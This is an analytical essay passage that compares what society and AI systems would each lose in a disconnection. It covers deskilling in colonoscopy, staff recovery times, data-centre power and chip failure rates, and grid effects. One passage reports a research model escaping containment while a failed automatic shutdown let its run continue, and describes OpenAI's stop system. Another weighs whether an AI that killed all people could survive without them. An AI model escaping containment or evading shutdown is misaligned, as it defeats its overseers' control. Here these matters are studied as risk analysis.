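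The detection rate with AI switched on gives more reason for doubt. ICT&health's *AI "assistance" during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* puts it at 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection; Zhou cites a review of 44 of them in which the rate rose from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. Either the Polish doctors had become worse even with help, or something else about the patients or the examinations had changed. In a *GI & Hepatology News* article carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that they took it as a sign of a real change in behaviour. Zhou thinks there were too few examinations to analyse the doctors individually.

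The size of the damage is also uncertain. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed. If the doctors did get worse, they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial comes closer to an actual disconnection, because the researchers took the AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which requires no laboratory analysis.

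| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9 to 36.3 percent mostly disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Individually, six doctors did worse, five did better and two did about the same.

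The trial was large enough to be informative about the experienced doctors. Its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, but just excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's adjusted estimate. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different measures. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, partly because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

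Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI. A habit of waiting for the AI to point things out might do most harm in the first unassisted cases and then fade. A loss curve would then show an initial drop in quality followed by recovery over weeks or months. The Norwegian figures average the whole period after removal, so they can't show how long such a drop might last.

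Okumura and colleagues observed doctors in Japan for three years and found that their unassisted detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may simply improve over such a long period. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the AI might be drawing attention to trivial growths, because examinations without it found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. If so, withdrawing the AI could help doctors find the most serious growths, much as novice programmers in Italy briefly did better without ChatGPT. However, the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have been more likely to have cancer.

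In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. That seems right. It would be a mistake to assume that doctors who learned before AI arrived lose no skill, but these studies also don't support a fall of a fifth that persists for years. The studies also cover only one task, looking at a screen, which the doctors kept performing throughout, whereas a programmer who has not written code unaided for three years has had far less practice.

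### Staff whom nobody hired

A workforce can also lose a skill without any worker forgetting it, if the people who have it retire and nobody trains successors. This loss is hard to see in employment statistics because layoff counts don't include people whom firms never hired.

One way to estimate the gap is to compare the number of jobs in an occupation with the number its earlier trend predicts. The estimate depends on how far that trend would have continued, and it doesn't identify the cause, since firms also hire less when interest rates rise or when they have recently hired too many people. For recovery, the cause matters less than whether workers were laid off or never hired, because those who were never hired are harder to replace. A laid-off claims handler knows the job and may come back within weeks, while someone who never got the job has to learn it from the beginning and needs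 an experienced colleague to teach them.

The effect on recovery time is easy to estimate for a single function:

weeks to recover = (people needed − people available) ÷ people hired per week + weeks of training

Suppose the imaginary insurer needs 200 people to decide all its claims by hand, and so 190 to decide 95 percent of them. It has 50 left who know the work, can hire 7 a week, and trains each new hire for 10 weeks. Hiring the other 140 takes 20 weeks, and training the last of them takes 10 more, which gives the 30 weeks in the earlier table. With 120 experienced people, it would need only 20 weeks.

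An insurer can go from 120 experienced staff to 50 without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of them leave each year and the firm replaces none, about 52 remain after eight years. Its output might stay normal and its AI might work perfectly throughout, so its daily results would not show that its recovery time had grown by half.

One firm's recovery time can't simply be applied to a whole country, because if all insurers lost AI together, they would compete for the same recruits. If this halved the insurer's hiring rate to 3.5 a week, even with pay high enough to attract people from other work, the formula gives a recovery time of 50 weeks instead of 30. The employers those people left would then be short of staff.

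### Testing a recovery time

Organisations often have a recovery time objective, which is the longest interruption they aim to allow for a function, such as four hours for card payments. This can look like an estimate of recovery time, but it is a target, and managers may choose it based on what customers will tolerate without knowing whether staff can achieve it. An estimate should be based on how long people took to recover in a real interruption or a drill, with the objective recorded separately.

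EU law requires banks to go further. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers the technology that financial firms buy from outside suppliers, which can include AI services. For services that support critical or important functions, a firm must have an exit plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically, and the contract must provide for an adequate transition period.

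These plans provide good estimates for replacing one AI with another, because firms must list their connections and name a substitute. They are less useful for a sudden cut, because they rely on a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working while the bank leaves, as Claude did for most Pentagon users. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave customers no such period. Plans can also fail together if many banks name the same substitute, which would have to take on all their work in the same week.

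A live drill can measure the early stages of recovery directly. The clock should start when the AI stops, because starting it when a manager declares an emergency leaves out the time it took to notice. The drill should be staffed by the people who would do the work in a real disconnection, not the specialists who wrote the plan. Output should count as recovered only after it has stayed at the stated share for several days, since staff can often keep up for one day by working late.

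Most drills last hours or days, so they can't measure how long recertification or hiring takes. If a team has reached only 70 percent of normal output when a two-day drill ends, its time to reach 95 percent should be recorded as "more than two days". Recording it as two days, or leaving the team out because it hadn't recovered by the end, would make the average too short. Organisations can test the slow stages on a small scale by taking one substitute model through the full approval process, or by training one group of new staff to work without AI and recording when their output matches that of experienced colleagues. Regular days without AI would both measure people's remaining skill and give them practice.

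An untested plan usually fails because of something small that its writers took for granted, such as a password that only one former employee knew, a data feed missing from the list, or a substitute that handles only a tenth of the volume. GitLab, a company that hosts software code, found several such faults in January 2017, when an engineer accidentally deleted its main database. According to the company's account, its regular backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and the emails that should have warned staff never reached them. GitLab recovered most of its data from a copy about six hours old, which an engineer happened to have made for another purpose.

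## Measuring what AI systems lose without power, hardware and upkeep

An AI system stops the moment its machines lose power, but the machines can stay in working order for years. The AI side's loss curve, which shows the share of running capacity lost at each moment, therefore has a shape that depends on which supply fails.

A chip needs electricity, cooling and working parts all at once, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A site with power for all its machines, cooling for 60 percent of them and 95 percent of its chips in working order can run at 60 percent:

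running capacity = the smallest of (share powered, share cooled, share working)

Losses from separate shortages therefore can't be added together. Replacing the broken chips wouldn't help this site until somebody fixed the cooling. The table gives rough timings for a large site when one supply stops and the others continue.

| What stops | When running capacity starts to fall | How far it falls |
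|---|---|---|
| Grid power, if the backup fails | At once | To zero |
| Grid power, if the backup works | When generator fuel runs out, after half a day to a few days | To zero |
| Cooling | Within minutes | To what the remaining cooling can support |
| Repairs and spare parts | Weeks to months for power and cooling equipment, gradually for chips | By about 9 percent a year if only chips fail |
| New chips | Gradually, as old chips fail | By the same 9 percent a year, but the expected growth is lost too |

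### Batteries, fuel and cooling

Batteries take over as soon as the grid fails. Designers usually size them for five to fifteen minutes at full load, which gives the generators time to start. The generators then run until their fuel is gone. The Uptime Institute's design standard for data centres sets a minimum of 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store enough for a day or two.

After that, the site depends on deliveries. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a site that draws 100 megawatts needs

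100,000 kW × 24 hours ÷ 4 kWh per litre = 600,000 litres a day

That is about 17 large tanker loads. In a full cut the tankers stop coming, and a site with two days of fuel runs normally for 48 hours and then shuts down. Its cumulative loss over two weeks is 171 percent-weeks, compared with 200 if the generators had never started. The fuel saves the same 29 percent-weeks in any cut longer than two days, so it greatly reduces the loss in a three-day cut but barely changes it in a year-long one. Some newer sites generate their own electricity from piped gas, so they depend more on the gas supply than on the grid.

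A cooling failure can stop the machines before the batteries run down. Suppose a rack of AI chips draws 120 kilowatts and shares 200 litres of cooling water, and the pumps keep turning but nothing removes heat from the water. Warming a litre by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the time for the water to warm by 20 °C is

200 × 4.2 × 20 ÷ 120 = 140 seconds

Chips slow down or shut off when they get too hot, so overheating usually reduces running time without destroying the chips. But if a site's batteries power the chips but not the cooling, the site has only a couple of minutes of useful backup, whatever the batteries' rating.

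### Equipment that wears out early

Backup equipment may also fail sooner than its designers planned. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried in August, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. While a company trains a model, hundreds of thousands of chips can speed up and slow down together within milliseconds. A one-gigawatt site may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second, according to Drew Baglino, whose company is developing equipment to manage these swings.

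The swings have broken the cranks of small gas engines, cracked turbines, and made cooling systems malfunction or wear out early. Operators have sometimes had to replace the batteries that smooth out the swings within months or even weeks. If the same batteries also carry the site through power failures, a worn set may not last until the generators start.

A person involved in financing data centres told Malik that some run only about 80 percent of the time, which would mean 73 days of downtime a year. Microsoft requires 99.999 percent reliability from a planned campus in West Texas, which allows about five minutes a year. The 80 percent figure comes from one unnamed source, and several of the named experts sell equipment that would reduce the problem. Still, almost everyone Malik interviewed said the physical strain was evident.

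Even an accurate uptime figure wouldn't show how long a site could run without repairs. The usual formula is

uptime = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

A site that runs for 8 days and then needs 2 days of repairs has an uptime of 80 percent, as does one that runs for 80 days and then needs 20. In an upkeep cut nobody makes the repairs, so the first site would stop after about 8 days and the second after about 80. Estimating the loss therefore requires the operator's repair logs, and the estimate must distinguish failures that stop a whole site from those that stop a single hall.

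### Chips that fail one at a time

Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of these interruptions. If each of those faults hit a different chip, 1.3 percent of the chips had a fault in that period, or about 9 percent a year.

Some of those chips probably needed only a reset, so 9 percent may overstate how many would be lost for good. But Meta's servers held eight chips each, and one faulty chip may put all eight out of use if nobody is there to isolate or replace it. With a steady failure rate, the share of chips still usable after *t* years is e^(−0.09t) if each fault disables only one chip. If each fault disables the whole server, the share is e^(−0.72t), because a server with eight chips has eight times the failure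 rate of a single chip.

| Time without repairs | Lost if a fault disables one chip | Lost if a fault disables a server of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 16% |
| 1 year | 9% | 51% |
| 5 years | 36% | 97% |

The type of work determines which column is closer. A model that serves users can often keep running on the remaining chips, while a large training run has to stop and restart without the faulty server. Both columns leave out pumps, transformers and other shared equipment, and newer chips may fail at different rates from the H100s of 2024.

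Over a year, the slower of these declines adds up to a loss of about 227 percent-weeks, more than the 171 from the two-week power cut. But running capacity never falls by more than 9 percent that year, and users might notice nothing for most of it.

### Stopping the supply of new chips

If chip deliveries stopped, existing machines would all keep running. The main early effect would be to end the rapid growth in computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an October estimate by their colleagues at the research group Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. It has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

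The total stock has grown at a similar rate. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over that year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6.

Suppose the stock of chips would have kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, but deliveries stop, including replacements for failed chips. After three months, running capacity is 2 percent below its level at the stop and 22 percent below where it would have been. After a year, the figures are 9 percent and 64 percent. The smaller figure is useful to an operator who wants to know whether today's customers will still get a service, and the larger one to an investor who has paid for next year's expansion. The loss curves defined earlier measure losses against normal activity before the cut, so they show the smaller loss. Anyone who counts lost growth for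 the AI side has to count it for society too.

Old chips would also become more valuable. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of total Nvidia computing power around four years after their introduction. Their share falls mostly because newer, faster chips are added, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the old chips have failed. Operators retire many working chips because better ones are available, but they would have good reason to keep them if deliveries stopped.

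When AI computing capacity is growing fast, factories can replace destroyed chips sooner. If capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, chipmakers supplied about 62 percent of the year-end stock during that year. If every AI chip were then destroyed but the factories survived, they could replace the stock in about 20 months at the same pace.

Power equipment can take longer. Large transformers are built to order, and buyers have recently had to wait two years or more. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* says that a skilled builder can finish a data centre in under a year, but that new energy generation to supply it could take a decade. The decade is for building new supply, so it doesn't apply to a site that only needs reconnecting to a working power station.

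### Lost time and lasting loss

A power cut harms AI systems mainly by stopping them from running, because their saved weights survive without electricity. A model is lost for good only if every copy is destroyed. If an operator keeps three copies and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. The chance is higher if all three are in the same building, because one fire could destroy them all.

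Other things do disappear at the moment of the cut. An agent halfway through a task may lose the contents of its working memory. A training run can resume only from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers the training program needs. If the operator saves one every hour, a sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours for a run on 10,000 chips. Meta's run was interrupted every three hours but still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

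On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitors found that a research model in training had gained limited internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October.

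A complete stop of eleven days is a loss of 157 percent-weeks of the suspended work. The loss for OpenAI as a whole was probably much smaller, since it could use the chips for other work. The company still had its electricity, chips and staff, so nothing physical delayed the restart. It spent the time finding the cause and adding two independent layers of protection. The recovery time therefore depended on how long OpenAI took to satisfy itself that a restart was safe.

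TechSpot reports that after the pause, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. The saved weights may have been usable, but the computing that had gone into them no longer counted toward a finished product. An operator's decision can therefore turn an interruption into a permanent loss even when no hardware is damaged.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), attributes the delay to the machines storing their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. The system also stops output if the central control goes down, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

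Measuring running capacity from electricity meters can give too high a figure when an operator switches off an AI system. The chips still have power and still work, so the meters might show only a partial drop while the model produces nothing. Machines that the operator withholds from the system should therefore count as lost to it, even if they are idle or running something else.

### When 3.9 gigawatts leave the grid

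Suddenly disconnecting data centres also affects everyone else on the same grid. Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. If a large customer disconnects, they briefly produce more than the remaining customers use, and voltage and frequency rise.

Data centres in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of them, switched to their own generators on 22 July 2026. According to the grid's operator, PJM (2026), they did so because of a routine disturbance on the transmission network, and they had been drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts. Malik's report compares that to the demand of almost four cities the size of Boston. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, puts the start at about 7:55 in the morning and reports a voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

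It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history, and it affected the whole Eastern Interconnection, the network that joins the grids of the eastern United States. Operators had to act quickly to correct the imbalance, but PJM says the grid suffered no reliability problem it couldn't resolve. 404 Media attributes the event to a single data centre, which doesn't fit PJM's account of many switching at once.

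The AI side may have lost almost nothing that morning. The data centres disconnected from the grid to protect their machines, which kept running as long as the generators started. Many of those machines had nothing to do with AI. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what AI systems lose in a power cut, but it is good evidence that a disconnection can harm society within seconds even while every AI service stays up. An estimate should list that harm separately, because it comes from the suddenness of the disconnection and would be the same if steelworks had disconnected instead.

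Advance warning would avoid most of this disruption. If the data centres had reduced their demand over an hour, power stations could have reduced their output to match. Reconnection should also be gradual, because 3.9 gigawatts of demand returning all at once would leave the grid short of power. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported in August that PJM was considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. By November, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, had each sent proposals to the federal energy regulator (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

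Ride-through rules would shift some risk from the grid to the data centres, because their machines would have to tolerate voltage swings they now avoid.

### If nobody came back

All the recovery times above assume that people eventually return to repair the machines. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about what would happen if they never did. One of these writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that caused this would probably doom itself.

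People run the power stations and make the many parts that keep the stations working. AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processor lasts about five to seven years. Replacing one requires a supply chain with only a few firms at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is known only to engineers who learned it on the job.

An AI might learn to do all this, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice. People would also notice it practising chipmaking far more easily than they would notice a hidden motive, AI Impacts adds. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument assumes a system with long-term goals. A system without them might not care about surviving, though it would also have less reason to seize control.

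This is a strong argument that today's AI systems depend on people, but it gives little indication of how long that dependence would last. A commenter under the post objects that the argument shows only that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many.

Existing hardware could last a long time if it didn't depend on the grid. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and processors might run for decades if they stay cool and free of dust. People who expect everything to stop within days or weeks are usually thinking of the grid, whose power stations need fuel and constant attention, while those who expect AI to last for years are thinking of a few machines with their own power supply. In both cases, nearly all running capacity would be lost quickly.

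Both can be right because the stock of chips is so large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips, drawing over 10 gigawatts. If one chip in a thousand still had power after the grid failed, AI systems would lose 99.9 percent of their running capacity but still have the equivalent of more than 15,000 H100s.

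A typical chip life of five to seven years is compatible with some chips lasting for decades. If chips kept failing at Meta's fault rate of 9 percent a year, half would have failed after just under eight years, but about 17 percent would still work after 20. A steady rate over 20 years is a guess, since old equipment may fail faster and lightly used equipment more slowly.

Lasting on old machines is still much easier than being self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could keep growing their own population with no human labour, which means running the mines and chip factories as well as the power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks such systems are more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives them less than a 10 percent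 chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee also doubts that the bodies are good enough, especially the hands, and stresses repair. A robot that has to return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out can't replace a worker who can work for decades. Lee also notes that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't.

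They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then, because automating chip production is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

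The length of that restart strongly affects the loss curve because the existing chips keep failing in the meantime. At 9 percent a year, 41 percent of the chips would still work after 10 years and 17 percent after 20, before any losses from missing power or cooling. If Lee is right that a restart would take decades, an AI side without people would lose most of its chips before the first replacement arrived. If Cotra is right, its capacity might start to recover while many of the old chips still worked.

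Self-sufficiency is also a matter of degree, and Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more useful for policy. One is the number of people a given population of AI systems would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people to do the remaining physical tasks. Lee thinks the number is more likely tens of millions, because the work is scattered. If a material comes from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when the machinery jams.

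## Comparing the two losses in a worked example

Nobody has measured both loss curves for the same disconnection, so any comparison has to use assumed numbers. This example uses two societies, one that depends on AI a little and one that depends on it deeply, and considers two kinds of year-long disconnection. In the first, a power cut shuts down every AI data centre. In the second, the power stays on, but society gets no AI services and nobody repairs the machines. Society's loss is a share of its normal economic output, and AI's loss is a share of its normal running capacity.

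### The assumptions

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Shallow dependence: society's loss just after the cut | 4% of output |
| Shallow dependence: time constant | 12 weeks |
| Deep dependence: society's loss just after the cut | 30% of output |
| Deep dependence: time constant | 104 weeks |
| AI's loss without power | 100% of running capacity |
| Machines that fail in a year without repairs | 9% |

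Surveys give the 4 percent some support. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, American workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026 and reported that it saved them 2.2 percent of their working hours. Output would fall by about 2 percent if workers had to put the saved hours back in, and by about 6 percent if every assisted hour produced nothing. The survey relies on workers' own estimates of time saved and leaves out systems that run without a worker, such as fraud scoring. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian report on the outages of 3 September, remarks that the world surprisingly did not stop. That is consistent with shallow dependence, but the outages overlapped for at most about an hour and a half.

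With a 12-week time constant, society returns to 99 percent of normal output after about 17 weeks. That recovery is plausible if people still know how to do the work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use generative AI for 40 percent of job tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half do. Workers who don't use it could show their colleagues how to manage without it. A 12-week constant would be too short for functions like the imaginary insurer's, which took 30 weeks to return to people.

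Deep dependence describes a possible future. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment at two companies in which programmers with GitHub Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks. Reversing that gain would reduce the programmers' output by 21 percent, so a 30 percent loss for the whole economy is large by comparison. A loss that size is easier to imagine if the fallbacks have gone. In the earlier illustration with an elasticity of 0.5, output falls by 4 percent if the fallback covers about a third of AI's work and by 30 percent if it covers about a twentieth. The 104-week time constant has the least evidence behind it. At that rate, society takes more than three and a half years to return to 95 percent of its former output.

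### The calculation

With shallow dependence, the formula for a fading loss gives

4 × 12 × (1 − e^(−52/12)) = 47.4 percent-weeks

Dividing by 52 weeks gives 0.9 percent of the year's output. With deep dependence, the same steps give

30 × 104 × (1 − e^(−52/104)) = 1,228 percent-weeks

or 24 percent of the year's output.

Without power, AI loses 100 percent of its capacity for all 52 weeks of the year. Two days of generator fuel would reduce the year's loss by about half a percentage point.

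If the power stays on but repairs stop, 91 percent of the machines still work at the end of the year. With a steady failure rate, the average share working during the year is

(1 − 0.91) ÷ −ln(0.91) = 0.954

so AI loses 4.6 percent of the year's capacity. The 227 percent-weeks given earlier for the same hardware equals 4.4 percent, because that calculation treated 9 percent as a continuous rate, which leaves slightly more machines working.

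| Dependence | What stops | Society's loss over the year | AI's loss over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | AI's power | 0.9% | 100% |
| Shallow | AI services and upkeep | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Deep | AI's power | 24% | 100% |
| Deep | AI services and upkeep | 24% | 4.6% |

With shallow dependence, AI loses about 110 times as much as society when the power to AI stops, but only 5 times as much when services and upkeep stop. With deep dependence, AI loses about 4 times as much as society in a power cut, but society loses about 5 times as much as AI when services and upkeep stop.

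Society's curves leave out the cost of adapting, which counts toward its vulnerability. With shallow dependence and no services or upkeep, society would have to spend 3.7 percent of a year's output on adapting before its loss matched AI's.

### When the order reverses

Society's loss shrinks over time, while the loss from broken machines keeps growing. The table gives the average loss from the disconnection to the end of each period.

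| Period after the cut | Society, shallow dependence | Society, deep dependence | AI without upkeep | AI without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3.4% | 29% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 13 weeks | 2.4% | 28% | 1.2% | 100% |
| 1 year | 0.9% | 24% | 4.6% | 100% |
| 5 years | 0.2% | 11% | 20% | 100% |

If services and upkeep stop, even the society with shallow dependence loses more than AI for about the first 21 weeks. With deep dependence, society's total loss stays larger than AI's for just under three and a half years.

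Adding up the whole loss avoids choosing a period, but if nobody repairs the machines, AI always loses more, however small its loss in the years that matter to the people making the estimate. Vogel and Langendörfer (2026), in *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS*, calculate the whole loss for technical systems after a disturbance. Their formula gives the same total as the earlier long-run limit, L₀ × τ, which is 48 percent-weeks for shallow dependence and 3,120 for deep. But it requires a loss that fades, and AI's total never stops growing without repairs.

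Recovery time matters less than one might expect in the shallow case. A loss that starts at 4 percent and never fades averages 4 percent over the year, still below AI's 4.6. The starting loss would have to be larger as well. These are the starting losses at which society and AI come out equal over a year without services or upkeep:

| Society's time constant | Starting loss that equals AI's 4.6% |
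|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 20% |
| 26 weeks | 11% |
| 52 weeks | 7% |
| 104 weeks | 6% |

A society that starts 30 percent down would lose less than AI only if its time constant were under about 8 weeks.

None of these changes can make society lose more than AI if the power cut lasts as long as society's loss of services, because AI's loss is already 100 percent. Society could lose more only if the machines got their power back much sooner than society got its services back. With deep dependence and a year without services, society would lose more if the machines were without power for less than about 12 weeks.

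### The hardware figure is the weakest input

The 9 percent comes from Meta's 2024 training run, and newer evidence from the same company suggests a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 chips, compared with about 3.8 in the 2024 run. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about 30 percent of the newer interruptions. If each server held eight chips, as in 2024, those faults amount to about 3 percent of chips a year.

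This lower rate may be too optimistic for a disconnection, because Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to their own work on specific faults and to isolating faulty chips. But many faults do no lasting damage. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware.

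Automation could also keep a site going for a while. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. But software can only take a faulty machine out of use, not replace the broken part, and Salpekar and colleagues describe automation that removes whole servers. With nobody to return those servers to use, AI would lose far more than 4.6 percent.

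IBM's experience suggests a figure in between. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of IBM's host machines crashed each month on average, and 5 percent at worst. A common cause was failure of the board that holds the chips, and the vendor usually had to repair it.

| Evidence | AI's loss over a year without repairs |
|---|---|
| Newer Meta run, each fault disables one chip | 1.6% |
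| 2024 Meta run, each fault disables one chip | 4.6% |
| IBM's average month, no crashed host returns | 11% |
| IBM's worst month repeated all year, no crashed host returns | 25% |
| 2024 Meta run, each fault disables a server of eight | 29% |

The last two figures exceed the 24 percent that society loses with deep dependence, so they reverse which side loses more. Both are probably too high. IBM's worst month was not typical, some crashed hosts work again after a restart, and an operator facing a long disconnection would try to use the seven good chips beside a bad one. But the table leaves out cooling and power equipment, whose failure could stop an entire site.

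The ranking of the two losses is more secure when dependence is shallow, because even the lowest hardware figure, 1.6 percent, is above society's 0.9 percent. Society would lose more over the year only if fewer than about 2 percent of the machines failed or if its own loss were larger.

### Shares, money, deaths and irreversible damage

All these comparisons treat 1 percent of society's output as equal to 1 percent of AI's running capacity. Dividing each loss by normal activity is common practice. For example, *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes an index for regional economies after earthquakes that divides direct and indirect losses by the normal value of business over the same period. But that index compares economies with each other, not a country with a stock of machines.

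Measuring both losses in dollars makes them comparable. Suppose the society is the United States, whose economy produces about $30 trillion a year, and AI services are worth 2 percent of that, or $600 billion. Society's loss is then about $270 billion with shallow dependence and $7.1 trillion with deep dependence. AI's loss is $600 billion in a power cut. If only services and upkeep stop, the failed machines account for $27 billion of capacity, which is a tenth of society's loss even with shallow dependence.

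The answer changes again if we measure the operators' monetary loss by their sales. When they stop serving society, they sell nothing, so they lose the full $600 billion even though nearly all their machines still work.

| Unit | Shallow, power stops | Shallow, services and upkeep stop | Deep, power stops | Deep, services and upkeep stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own activity | AI | AI | AI | Society |
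| Value of lost capacity | AI | Society | Society | Society |
| Operators' lost sales | AI | AI | Society | Society |

*The table names the side that loses more over a year.*

The dollar figures also overlap because an operator's income is part of the country's output, so adding the two losses together would count some of that income twice. A deeply dependent society would probably spend more than 2 percent of its output on AI, but spending would have to reach 24 percent before AI's loss in a power cut matched society's.

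Money is most useful for comparing unlike events. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that technology outages in November 2026 cost the United States more than $6 billion, a figure that can be compared with the costs of strikes and storms. But financial cost can be a poor guide to how serious a loss is. Mastercard describes a cyberattack that shut down the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion. It also describes attacks on hospitals that diverted emergency patients elsewhere, and a hospital outage could be worse than the factory shutdown even if it cost far less.

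If loss were measured in deaths, society would lose more in any disconnection that killed people, because stopping a machine doesn't count as a death. For example, if a disconnection raised deaths by 0.1 percent in a country where three million people die each year, society would lose 3,000 lives and the AI side would lose none. A death toll is essential for deciding whether to risk a disconnection, but it can't show whether AI systems depend on people.

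Measuring loss by the time until irreversible damage can also reverse the ranking. In a power cut, AI loses all its running capacity at once but may suffer no permanent loss for years if somebody keeps a readable copy of the weights. Society might lose only a few percent of its output and still suffer permanent harm within hours if that few percent includes a hospital's only working system for emergency calls. An average over the whole economy is useless for this estimate, which needs a list of functions whose failure does permanent harm and the number of hours or days each can run on stored supplies and manual work.

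In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra avoids the problem of units by measuring both losses as a fall in the same sector's output, once without people and once without machines. Farms would produce nothing without people, and their yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because each side needs the other. Cotra defines "parity" as the point at which removing AI from a sector first does more damage than removing all the people. Cotra thinks AI research has not reached parity, because it would probably stop within weeks without people.

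This method clearly ranks the two losses in any sector with a measurable output, but it doesn't count what either side loses outside that sector. If a farm stopped feeding people, for example, the harm to society would be far greater than the farm's lost sales.

### What an average leaves out

So far each case has had a single result. Suppose instead that the society with shallow dependence has a 99 percent chance of the 0.9 percent loss and a 1 percent chance of a collapse that costs 60 percent of the year's output. Its mean loss is

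0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.5 percent

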